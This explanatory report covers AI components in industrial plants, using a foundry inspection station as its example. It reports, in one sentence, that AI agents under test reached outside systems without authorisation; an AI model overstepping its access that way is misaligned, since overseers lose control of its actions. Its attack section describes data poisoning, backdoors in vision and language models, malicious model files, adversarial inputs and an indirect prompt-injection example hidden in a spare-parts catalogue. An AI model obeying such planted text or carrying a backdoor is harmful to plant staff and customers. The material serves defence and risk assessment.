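A network can learn accidental cues in its training images instead of the defects themselves. Suppose the supplier photographed 500 defective castings in its laboratory under a white lamp, while its 5,000 images of good castings came from a conveyor under yellow light. The rule "white light means defective" is correct for all 5,500 images and is easier to learn than the appearance of a crack. Training only lowers the average error, so the network may rely on the lighting. The network would then pass any test that used images from the same two places. In the foundry, where every casting passes under the same lamp, the inspection station might reject everything or nothing. With a record of the camera and lamp used for each image, an engineer could spot the problem in minutes.

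A component can lose accuracy even if its original data were good, because the plant changes. VDA distinguishes two forms of this drift. In data drift, the inputs change, for instance when new moulding sand leaves darker surfaces on the castings. In concept drift, the correct answer for a given input changes, for instance when a customer no longer accepts small pores that it used to tolerate. The images then look the same as before, but some of the old labels are wrong. VDA lists new material batches, new suppliers, tool wear and ageing sensors among the causes.

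Figures from Liveline suggest how often this matters. The company manages over 200 pairs of models on ten production lines, each with a process simulation and a control model trained on it. Its software starts an average of 3.2 retraining cycles per product per quarter, or about one every four weeks. Equipment or process changes trigger 68% of these cycles. Declining performance triggers the other 32%, or about one cycle per product per quarter. After retraining, 78% of the models pass the company's tests (Gu et al.). These are the company's own unaudited figures, all from polymer processing, and they reflect its retraining rules as well as drift. Still, a foundry whose sand, moulds and alloys vary in quality should not expect a station with fixed weights to stay accurate for years.

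### How much is documented today

The best measurements of documentation cover public models, which many suppliers use as a starting point. Models on Hugging Face are usually documented in a model card, a page describing what the model is for, how it performs and where it fails. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of the models there. Half of the roughly 1.25 million cards had fewer than about 240 words. Popular models are more likely to have a card. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models had one in January 2026, though the quality of these cards was very uneven.

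Model cards tend to serve developers better than users. In a sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found the model's architecture, test metrics and computing needs in more than 90%. Only about 60% mentioned uses for which the model is unsuitable, and about 20% explained how to interpret its results.

Few models name their training data in a form that software can trace. Jewitt and colleagues examined the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Only 7.1% listed a training dataset, and 29.6% named the model on which they were based. This count misses data described only in the text of a model card, and most of the models counted have never received a "like" from a user. Among models with at least one like and the models these were built on, Jewitt and colleagues could connect about 26% to an identifiable dataset, directly or through an earlier model. They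 could not match almost one in five of 12,514 dataset names to an actual dataset. Of the 3,338 datasets they could trace all the way to an application, 35% had no README, the file that normally contains the description.

Large AI companies are not much more forthcoming. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies adapt. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, 20 of them about how the company obtained and processed its data and what the data contain. The average score was 41, and training data were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

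The average in 2024 was 58, but the two figures are hardly comparable because 55 indicators are new and only nine are unchanged. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs published the computing effort and energy use of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and averaged 78, so a company can be open about its models and still compete. Published weights do not imply documented training data, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most influential, averaged only 30.

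None of these studies covers the suppliers of inspection stations or predictive maintenance. Suppliers to the car industry may keep better records because their customers audit them. But VDA names missing or incomplete documentation of training data and model versions as a typical obstacle in such audits, which suggests that gaps are common in that industry too.

### What a plant cannot do without records

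The foundry knows its own alloys, lamps and mould types, but without a record of the training data it has nothing to compare them with, so it cannot tell which of its castings that data does not cover.

Without documentation of the training data, faults have to be traced by trial and error. When the reject counter jumps to 400, the foundry can clean the lens, change the lamp and go back to the old sand, one at a time, to see what helps. If the data were documented, an engineer could first check whether they included any castings made with the new sand.

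Suppose the supplier later discovers that one customer's 3,000 images had the wrong labels. It must then find out which models it trained on them and which machines run those models. Foundries are used to tracing which castings came from a contaminated melt and warning the customers, and the car industry's quality standard, IATF 16949, includes traceability requirements. The equivalent for a model is an unbroken record that links each dataset to the weight files trained on it and to the serial numbers of the machines that run them. If the record has a gap, the supplier must either warn every customer or guess which ones are affected. It faces the same problem when someone finds a fault in a public pre-trained model whose name it did not record.

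The foundry also cannot find out whether its process data went into a product that its competitors use. CISA and its co-authors call measurements such as temperatures, pressures and flow rates "ephemeral" because they normally lose their value quickly. Once a model has retained them, however, they may reveal trade secrets or patterns of activity for much longer. For example, a supplier might train a model on the foundry's furnace data to predict porosity. A competitor who buys this model never sees the data, but can enter an alloy, vary the melt temperature and note where the predicted porosity is lowest. The result may well be close to the foundry's own recipe. Deleting the original files does not change the model's weights, so the supplier would normally have to retrain the model without the foundry's data.

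CISA and its co-authors therefore advise owners to set a data usage policy that covers where their data are stored, how they are transmitted and whether they are encrypted. Owners should also know how a vendor accesses the data, especially from abroad, because a foreign government may be able to give that vendor orders. Such a policy helps with future data, but for a model it has already bought, the foundry depends on the supplier's records and honesty.

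### Why not just test the station?

A plant manager who bought the station to catch defects might object that the origin of the data does not matter, because even excellent documentation is no use if the station misses them. For many questions she is right. Checking a hundred castings of alloy C by hand would reveal the failure in the example more convincingly than any table from the supplier.

But she first has to know that alloy C needs testing. A foundry with 12 alloys, four mould types, three lamp settings and three shifts has 432 combinations. Testing each with 100 castings would mean checking 43,200 castings by hand, and most of those checks would reveal no problem. A table showing how many training images exist for each alloy and lamp setting might reduce the list to a dozen combinations. She also cannot safely reproduce every rare state of the furnace or the line.

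The foundry also needs records of the training data to judge how reliable the supplier's own test results are. If a test image was already in the training data, a correct answer may show only that the network has memorised it. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training and test data overlapped. Near-duplicates cause the same problem in a factory. Two castings made a minute apart from the same mould look almost identical, and a supplier that divides its images at random will often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Scaramuzza and Tamburri avoided this by training on earlier cables and testing on the next one. The foundry can avoid it by testing with its own castings, as long as it has not sent the supplier images of them.

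The manager's objection is therefore strongest for a plant that can test widely with its own products and weakest for one that relies on the supplier's scores. Neither plant can learn from an ordinary performance test whose process data was used to train the model.

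## Attacks through training data, models and inputs

An attacker who corrupts training data can cause the same faults as a tired inspector who mislabels castings, but can also choose which castings the station gets wrong. Attackers can also tamper with the weight file, the images the station receives in operation or, where a language-model assistant is used, the documents the assistant reads.

| Attack | What the attacker must reach | What changes | Why the plant may not notice |
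|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training images, their labels or stored process data | The weights | Average accuracy may hardly fall |
| Backdoor | The training data or the training itself, at any company in the supply chain | The weights, with an effect only when the trigger is present | Ordinary tests contain no trigger |
| Malicious model file | The file, in a public repository, at the supplier or on an update server | The computer that loads the file | The component keeps working |
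| Misleading input | The casting, the camera's view or the image data on their way to the model | Nothing in the component | The input looks normal to a person |
| Prompt injection | A document that the assistant reads | The assistant's answer or action | The instruction can be invisible and the answer plausible |

### Poisoned training data

The simplest form of poisoning is to change labels. In Bitkom's example, an attacker relabels birds as cats in a public image collection. A contractor who labels images for the foundry's supplier could mark every hairline crack of a certain shape as good. The station would then pass parts with these cracks, just as it does after an honest labelling mistake. The contractor would not need access to the foundry's network. According to Bitkom, a few manipulated examples can be enough, and they are usually difficult to find.

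Many plants also use anomaly detectors, which learn from records of normal operation and raise an alarm when new readings look different. Their training data have no labels for an attacker to swap, but if readings from an attack get into the normal records, the detector may later treat the same attack as normal. This can happen by accident, for instance when an engineer exports a month of historian data for training, unaware that an intruder manipulated a valve for two hours that month.

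### Eleven detectors on water-treatment data

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo et al., 2026) measures how much such contamination harms 11 anomaly detectors. It uses recordings from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down treatment plant in Singapore that researchers ran both normally and under staged attacks. The cleaned data contained 449,919 samples, each with 44 features (sensor readings and the states of pumps and valves). Of these samples, 54,621 (12.14%) came from attack periods.

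For most detectors, the training pool consisted only of normal samples, about 276,700 of them, drawn from the 70% of the data set aside for training. Ozbek and colleagues contaminated this pool in three ways. In random injection, they added randomly chosen attack samples as if they were normal. In similarity-targeted injection, they added the attack samples closest to the average normal sample. In feature-noise injection, they made small random changes to the values of some normal samples already in the pool.

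They used contamination budgets of 1, 3, 5 and 10%, always relative to the clean pool. If the clean pool has N samples and the budget is p, the attacker adds pN samples, and the pool grows to N + pN. The attack samples then make up this share of the final set:

pN / (N + pN) = p / (1 + p)

For a budget of p = 10%, the share is 0.1/1.1, or 9.09%. This corresponds to adding about 27,670 attack samples to 276,700 normal ones, for a total of 304,370. A budget of 1% gives a share of 0.99%. Feature noise doesn't enlarge the pool, so a budget of 10% alters exactly 10% of the samples.

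Ozbek and colleagues ran every combination three times with different random numbers, which made 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones. They set each detector's alarm threshold on clean, labelled data and tested it on other clean data. Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of attack samples that raise an alarm, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed attack samples. A perfect detector scores 1. On these data, a detector that raised an alarm for every sample would score about 0.22, so a detector that scores near that value is useless. The false-negative rate is the share of attack samples that the detector misses.

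| Detector and what it measures | Clean F1 | Clean false-negative rate | Largest F1 loss | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE: error of a neural network in reproducing 30 samples in sequence | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 | 0.44 |
| LOF: how sparse the data are around a sample | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 | 0.22 |
| ABOD: angles to neighbouring samples | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 | 0.20 |
| AE: error of a neural network in reproducing one sample | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 | 0.57 |
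| KNN: distance to the fifth-nearest training sample | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 | 0.20 |
| SVM: position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 | 0.75 |
| PCA: error after compression to the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 | 0.77 |
| HBOS: how rare each value is in a histogram | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 | 0.76 |
| CBLOF: distance to clusters of normal data | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 | 0.57 |
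| IForest: how few random cuts isolate a sample | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 | 0.73 |
| MCD: distance from a robust average | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 | 0.60 |

Four of the five best detectors on clean data lost about half or more of their F1 score at the smallest injection rate. With 1% random injection, the score fell from 0.876 to about 0.40 for LOF, from 0.848 to 0.34 for KNN, from 0.874 to 0.31 for ABOD and from 0.881 to 0.44 for LSTM-AE. One per cent is about 2,770 samples, which SWaT records in 46 minutes.

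Such a small share of attack samples is enough to impair KNN because it treats a sample as normal if at least five training samples are close to it. To limit computing time, KNN was trained on only 50,000 samples. If 1% of these come from attacks, there are about 500 attack samples, an average of 14 for each of the 36 attacks in the recordings, so an attack sample can easily have five near neighbours. The isolation forest (IForest) builds each of its 100 trees from just 256 samples, of which two or three would come from attacks, and its score did not suffer.

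Ozbek and colleagues give only approximate false-negative rates under contamination in their text. LOF, KNN and ABOD each missed more than about 70% of attack samples in at least one setting. LSTM-AE had a lower but still worrying peak, while PCA, SVM, HBOS, AE and MCD stayed lower. A low false-negative rate can also mean that a detector has begun to flag almost everything, so it has to be read together with the F1 score.

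Robustness alone is a poor reason to choose a detector. IForest's performance did not drop, but it missed 42% of attack samples even with clean training data. It may have missed a smaller share of attacks, because an attack lasts for many samples and one alarm may be enough. Ozbek and colleagues consider PCA and SVM the best compromise in their tests. PCA trained in 1.5 seconds and SVM in 17, while ABOD and KNN took more than four minutes.

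Similarity-targeted injection often did less damage than random injection at low injection rates, probably because attack samples near the average cover fewer kinds of attack. At a rate of 10%, however, it severely harmed LOF, KNN and ABOD. Feature noise had little effect, but it was very weak. Its standard deviation was 15% of the feature's own, and independent noise of that size widens the spread of the altered values by only about 1%. A steady bias in one sensor could have a very different effect.

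Ozbek and colleagues name several limits. They used one dataset and did not try to find the worst possible contamination. They tuned the two neural networks over hundreds of configurations but left most of the other detectors close to their default settings. They also kept the data for setting the alarm threshold clean, although in a real plant the same fault could reach those data too. A plant that has never recorded an attack would have no labelled attack samples for this step.

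The data split may also exaggerate some losses. Except for LSTM-AE, samples were assigned to training and testing at random, so two samples taken one second apart could end up in different sets. An injected attack sample may therefore be almost identical to one in the test set. This is realistic if a saboteur prepares the detector for one planned attack, but if the contamination came from an unrelated incident, LOF and KNN might do better than the table suggests.

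### Detectors that keep learning

Some detectors retrain regularly on new data from the plant, because drift would otherwise make them useless. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) studies an attacker who exploits this by falsifying the readings of one sensor. For example, the attacker may want to report a low water level while the tank is full, so that the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. A sudden false reading would raise an alarm, so the attacker shifts the readings in small steps. The detector accepts each step and learns from it, until the final false value also looks normal.

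In tests with artificial signals, the attacker often needed several times as much poisoned data as there was original training data, and in one configuration about 12 times as much. On SWaT data, Kravchik and colleagues tried to hide seven attacks on water-level sensors. The simpler of their two methods hid all seven when the detector examined two samples at a time, and six when it examined ten or more. They assume an attacker who knows the detector's weights and retraining schedule, and justify this by noting that state-sponsored groups often attack industrial systems. They worked with recorded data rather than a running plant, and their calculations were too slow to use in real time. An earlier paper, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), had concluded that detectors of this type resist poisoning better than models for images or malware.

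An injection of 1% ruined some detectors in the newer study, while the attacker in Kravchik and colleagues' study sometimes needed more poison than there was training data. Part of the difference lies in the detectors, since Kravchik and colleagues tested only autoencoders, and the performance of the comparable autoencoder in the newer study declined gradually. Access probably matters more, because Ozbek and colleagues put attack samples directly into the stored data, whereas an attacker at the sensor has to avoid triggering the detector's alarm at every step. This suggests that in a plant that retrains its detectors, write access to the historian deserves at least as much protection as the sensors.

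### Backdoors

A component with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. To plant a backdoor by poisoning, an attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and gives them all the same label, so that the model learns to link the two. If the trigger were a dot of blue paint and the label "good", the foundry's station would classify a cracked casting with a blue dot as good but otherwise work normally. An acceptance test without blue dots cannot reveal this, and the 3/n bound does not cover it. Bitkom warns that anyone who builds on a public pre-trained model may inherit a backdoor from it.

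Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of such an attack depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data. Researchers had long measured the effort for an attack by that percentage, which made large models look safe. The team, which included the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on text containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each of these documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to make the finished model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

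The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) on which the largest model was trained. If the attack had required 0.1% of the text, as an earlier experiment assumed, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents for the same model. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they adapted finished models. The attack needed a similar number of poisoned examples whether the clean data contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

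A backdoor that triggers more complex behaviour than producing gibberish might take more examples. Makers of language models train them further before release, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic training of this kind. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They also tested only language models, so the figure of 250 may not apply to a network that inspects castings. Still, the results undermine the idea that a public model must be safe because its training data are vast.

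*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no practical method would let the foundry, or an expert it hires, find a backdoor by examining the weights. The attacker in the paper is the company that trains the model. The paper describes two constructions, which differ in what the customer can examine.

One backdoor construction works for any model but assumes that the customer can only feed in inputs and look at outputs. It uses digital signatures, which let a computer check who issued a message. The attacker adds a hidden check that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer if a slightly altered input carries a valid signature. Without the secret key, nobody can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original unless they can forge signatures. The backdoor may also survive some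 further training by the customer.

The other construction hides a backdoor even from a customer who has the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed procedure exactly and manipulates only the random numbers it starts with. To detect this, the customer would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple types of model, those based on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The proof doesn't cover the much deeper networks used in inspection stations, but backdoors in those may still be undetectable.

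Both constructions assume a dishonest trainer, or an intruder with the same control over training. If a trigger depends on exact digital values, a mark on a casting in a foundry is unlikely to work, because lamp, lens and sensor noise change the pixels each time. The attacker would have to alter the image data between the camera and the software.

The October 2026 preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat from poisoning for backdoors that reach a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If an attacker plants such a backdoor with 500 examples, some with the trigger and some without, the training has learned the trigger rule from those 500 examples. A defender with 500 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises the triggers about as well. If the rule were too hard to learn from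 examples, the attacker's own training would have failed too. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues still stands, because their attacker uses the random numbers or changes the model directly.

This result is of limited help to a plant. The foundry has no labelled triggers and would probably see its first one only after an incident. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

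### Model files that carry malicious code

A weight file should contain only numbers, but some file formats can also hold instructions. Python's pickle format, which developers have long used for models, stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and the program that opens the file carries them out. Anyone who can replace such a file in a public repository, on the supplier's server or during a remote update can therefore run their own code on the computer that loads it.

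The weights can be good, so the foundry's station would keep sorting castings correctly while the code copied passwords or looked for other machines on the network. No test of the station's accuracy would reveal this. It is an ordinary software attack, which IT staff can deal with far better than a backdoor in the weights, because they can scan the file or insist on a format that stores only the weights and a description of their arrangement.

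Security companies have found malicious model files in public repositories. These finds prove that somebody uploaded harmful code, and perhaps that others downloaded it. Proving that a file harmed a plant would require more evidence, such as an investigation that traces a stoppage back to the file.

### Inputs that mislead a model

An attacker who can't influence training can instead look for inputs that a finished model gets wrong. Specialists call this evasion, and it often relies on changes that a person would hardly see. Write gᵢ for the effect on the score when pixel i becomes one brightness level lighter, and δᵢ for the number of levels by which the attacker changes it. For small changes, the score moves by roughly

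Σ gᵢ · δᵢ

In an image with a million pixels, changing one pixel by one of its 256 levels might move the defect score by only 0.0000005. An attacker who changes every pixel by one level, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by 0.5 in total. A cracked casting with a score of 0.9 then scores 0.4, which is below a rejection threshold of 0.5, and passes inspection. If the changes are random instead, most of them cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.0005. A supplier's report that the station tolerates image noise is therefore very weak evidence that it tolerates deliberate changes.

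An attacker needs access to the image data and some knowledge of the model to control individual pixels. Cruder methods change the object itself. Bitkom mentions patterns that could make a self-driving car confuse road signs. In the foundry, someone who has noticed that oily castings always pass could get bad ones through by oiling them, which requires no mathematics.

Falsified sensor readings can mislead models for process data in the same way, and Bitkom considers it possible that robots would then move incorrectly. A detector that compares several related readings is harder to evade, because a false tank level has to match the flow and the state of the pump. Kravchik and colleagues note that an attacker who controls only some of the sensors may find it very hard to cause serious physical damage without being detected, which was one of their reasons for studying poisoning.

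### Instructions hidden in documents

A language-model assistant receives its instructions and the documents it consults as a single text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore write instructions into a document that the assistant will read, which Bitkom describes as indirect prompt injection. For example, a spare-parts catalogue could contain an instruction, in white type on a white background, to recommend a particular bearing for every vibration fault. A maintenance technician who opened the catalogue would see nothing unusual, and the recommendation would sound reasonable.

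The hidden line doesn't change the model's weights, so comparing the model with its original file would show no difference. The damage it can do depends on whether the assistant only advises or can also act, for example by creating work orders or changing settings.

An attacker doesn't need to hide a command, since false information may be enough. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case in which a power-grid operator uses an assistant that consults manuals, fault reports and supplier notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and during a disturbance the assistant recommends an unsafe switching operation. The engineer on duty, tired and short of time, accepts it because it looks like the usual procedure. Other tools may then reuse the false information, which delays recovery. Agents can also overstep their limits without an attacker's instructions.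 In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems without authorisation.

### How likely are these attacks?

An intruder can get into a plant much more easily with a stolen password or through an exposed remote-maintenance connection than with poisoned images, so a plant manager with a limited security budget can reasonably question whether anyone would use them. Chigullapally and colleagues report that many industrial devices arrive with default passwords and receive few updates. Plants postpone security updates because installing them often means stopping the line.

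In the best-known industrial incidents, the attackers did not need to manipulate an AI model. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) lists the ransomware attack on the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in March 2019, which affected about 22,000 computers at some 170 sites, and the suspected cyber-attack that led Toyota to suspend all its factories in Japan in 2022. In 2021, ransomware led to the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline and disrupted fuel supplies on the US East Coast. The intruders had used a leaked password for an old remote-access account. These cases are several years old and show how severe such attacks can be rather than how common they are in 2026.

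Bitkom largely shares the manager's view. Its 2025 guide gives no numerical probabilities but says documented attacks on AI weaknesses hardly matter compared with conventional ones. Attacking a model requires preparation, time, expertise and access to the model or its data, and in most cases breaking in by conventional means still takes considerably less effort.

In a 2023 survey cited by the guide, about 17% of 139 industrial users of AI (roughly 24) reported attempts to deceive or bypass their systems. Only five cases were clear enough to classify. Three were evasion attacks, in recruitment and in image recognition for self-driving cars, and two were poisoning attacks, for example by employees who deliberately mislabelled training data. Bitkom mentions no damage to a plant in any of them. The survey found no greater danger for manufacturing than for other sectors, but with so few cases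 it could hardly have detected a difference.

The manager's argument is a convincing guide to what a plant should fix first, but a weaker reason to ignore the other attacks, because the two kinds of attack often overlap. An intruder with a stolen password can reach the historian or the folder of training images and poison the data there. Better passwords therefore make poisoning harder too.

An attack on the supplier bypasses a foundry's own defences, such as good passwords, because the foundry installs the compromised file itself. It may also cost less per victim than attacking foundries directly. If breaking into a supplier costs 20 times as much as breaking into one foundry, but the supplier's next update goes to 100 foundries, the cost per victim is a fifth as high.

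The small number of known cases is also hard to interpret, because some attacks on models may have been mistaken for ordinary faults. A ransomware attacker reveals the attack in order to be paid, whereas a backdoor works only as long as nobody notices it. This doesn't show that there are many hidden attacks, and the difference in motive partly supports the manager's view. A criminal who wants a ransom gains little from an inspection station that quietly passes cracked castings, though a saboteur, a foreign state or a resentful employee might gain a good deal.

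Bitkom expects attacks on AI weaknesses to increase markedly and names three conditions that make poisoning more likely to succeed: training data of unknown origin, unrestricted access to the model, and continuous learning in operation. The foundry's station was trained on data of unknown origin, but it doesn't learn in operation because its weights stay fixed between updates. Whether access to the model is unrestricted depends on who could open the supplier's training folder, and the foundry has probably never asked the supplier about this.

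## What plant staff do not know about the AI they run

At the foundry, a quality engineer chose the camera station, a security engineer looks after its network, and a shift worker stands next to it. Each of them lacks knowledge that would help detect a fault or an attack. The quality engineer does not know how the supplier built the station. The security engineer may not know that it contains AI or which other systems it exchanges data with, and the shift worker does not know when the station is wrong.

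### How each gap becomes a security risk

The quality engineer learns the station's oddities, for example that it rejects damp castings and sometimes misses cracks near an edge. When a customer returns a cracked casting, she adds the missed crack to her list of oddities and asks the supplier to retrain the network. This is reasonable if the fault is an ordinary one. But if an attacker has planted a backdoor, nobody looks for the attacker, and the supplier may overwrite the manipulated weights, which would have been evidence.

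An operator would become suspicious sooner if a PLC misbehaved than if a neural network did. If a PLC opens a gate with no casting at the light barrier, a part is broken or somebody has changed the program. Nobody can rule out particular mistakes by a working neural network, so the operator can explain almost any of them as a quirk.

The security engineer's device list may describe the station only as a camera with a network address. CISA and its co-authors warn that vendors who disclose too little can leave plant staff unaware of functions that open outside connections or change the usual engineering workflow. Suppose the station sends images to the supplier every night. If the security engineer knows this, she can record how much data it normally sends and where, and investigate any change. If she doesn't, she may block a connection the station needs, or get used to the nightly traffic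 and overlook an intruder who copies data out by the same route.

She also has to know what depends on the station. If she disconnects part of the network during a ransomware attack, the reject signal may fail and uninspected castings may go to customers. The agencies advise plants to keep an inventory of their AI components and everything that relies on them. They also want logs to identify AI components separately from people and ordinary machines. If the station and the technicians share an account, nobody can tell afterwards which of them changed a setting. The agencies give no figures on how many AI components are missing from plant inventories.

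The shift worker risks stepping in too late. If the station starts passing every casting at 2 a.m., the reject lamp stays dark, as it would on a good night. About six defective castings an hour then continue down the line, adding up to 25 by the end of her shift at 6 a.m. She could stop the station at once, but she would have to justify the lost production with only a feeling that the lamp has been off for too long.

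### Watching and taking over

Much of the operator's difficulty is older than industrial AI. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, deals with plants that ran on conventional control software. It argues that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Both tasks can be harder than the work that was automated.

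Experiments published in 1950 showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making people keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also called it an "impossible task" for a person to check a computer's decisions when the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people.

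People who cannot check a system often go along with it, which is usually called *overreliance*. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of a chat assistant and a dashboard for industrial tasks, lists signs of it, such as people accepting suggestions more often than the system is right, or accepting wrong suggestions more often than correct ones. CISA and its co-authors fear that staff who depend on an AI component will miss safety-related information whenever the component misses it.

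Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced worker brings a process to a new value with a few well-timed adjustments, whereas a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. According to Bainbridge, experts who have only watched the process for years may be beginners again, and they have to take over just when it is behaving unusually. They also need time to understand its current state. Workers who controlled plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

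Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual workers, which the next generation would not have. The foundry could face the same problem. An inspector who has examined castings by hand for 20 years can tell when the station is wrong, but her successor may never have done the job without it.

Automatic control can also hide a failure by compensating for it until the process is out of control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Neural networks rarely fail obviously, because drift lowers their accuracy without an error message and an attacker has good reason to hide a manipulation.

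Her paper argues from earlier studies, many of them about process plants and aircraft. Recent experiments that measure skill loss or alarm fatigue among factory staff are hard to find. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), 92 volunteers worked in a simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant with different kinds of support, which included AI for one group. Most were master's students of chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. People who have never run a plant by hand have little manual skill to lose, so such an experiment cannot measure skill loss. The case that AI causes skill loss therefore rests mainly on evidence from older automation and on expert judgement. The older evidence probably applies to AI too, since skills fade from lack of practice whatever kind of software does the work.

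### Why four out of five rejects are good castings

When the inspection station wrongly rejected 1% of good castings, two out of three castings in the foundry's reject bin were good. If the station instead caught 98% of the 50 defective castings in a shift and wrongly rejected 2% of the 9,950 good ones, about four out of five castings in the bin would be good.

| | Defective | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
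| Rejected | 49 | 199 | 248 |
| Passed | 1 | 9,751 | 9,752 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 49 of the 248 rejects are real defects, or about one in five. Yet the supplier can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 98%, because 9,800 of the 10,000 decisions are correct. The bin fills with good castings because there are 199 of them for every defective one, so even a small error rate produces many false rejects. If d is the share of defective castings, s the share of them that the station catches and f the share of good castings that it rejects, then the share of rejects that are real defects is

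s·d / (s·d + f·(1 − d))

For half the rejects to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.5%, roughly the defect rate itself.

The lamp comes on about every two minutes, but a real defect arrives only about every ten minutes. If the rejects are independent, the chance that ten in a row are all good castings is about 11%, so the worker will see such runs regularly. She learns that a reject is probably fine. If she put every rejected casting back on the line without looking, she would be right four times out of five but would send 49 defective castings to customers. This declining response to mostly false alarms is called *alarm fatigue*. It is an understandable reaction to the odds, so a reminder to be more careful will probably not change much. CISA and its co-authors warn that false alarms add to staff's mental load and can lead to further mistakes.

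The foundry could raise the rejection threshold. If this halved the false rejects but lowered the detection rate to 90%, about 31% of rejected castings would be defective, and the station would miss five defective castings per shift instead of one. The shift worker sees the false rejects every day, but the missed defects ship to the customer. Complaints from the line will therefore tend to push the threshold up, even where missed defects cost more than false rejects.

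False rejects can also conceal sabotage. A worker who knows the normal rate can easily spot a complete failure, because 20 minutes without a reject would almost never happen by chance. But if a manipulated model misses half of the defects it used to catch, the number of rejects falls only from 248 to about 224. Even if defects occur independently, the number has a standard deviation of about 16, so a count that low occurs in roughly one normal shift in 15. Real defects come in clusters, which makes the drop even harder to spot on the station's counter.

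### Do explanations help workers to catch mistakes?

If the station showed why it rejected a casting, the worker might recognise false rejects faster. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar idea with experienced staff at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in 2021. Fifty-six employees had 35 minutes to judge 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects such as missing or wrong components. The analysis excludes six employees who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The remaining 48 had an average of 13.8 years' experience.

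All participants saw a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from 0 to 100 calculated by an AI model. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could be wrong. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the image where the model detected a possible defect. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of defective boards that a worker rejected and the share of good boards that she approved.

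| | Model alone | Workers with score | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards found | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct predictions followed | – | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Time per image | – | 5.0 s | 4.9 s |

The heatmap helped considerably and did not slow the workers down. Without it, the experienced workers did worse than the model would have done alone, so adding a person to an unexplained model does not guarantee better inspection.

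The last two percentages need careful reading because the model's results imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 images, with two missed defects and three false alarms. On average, workers with heatmaps overruled about half a wrong prediction more than those without. They also followed about ten more correct predictions, which accounts for nearly all of their advantage. The experiment is therefore good evidence that heatmaps stop people from overruling correct predictions, but much weaker evidence that they help people notice wrong ones.

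In a second experiment, 113 radiologists examined chest X-rays with the same two kinds of support. Heatmaps again improved balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those who saw just the score.

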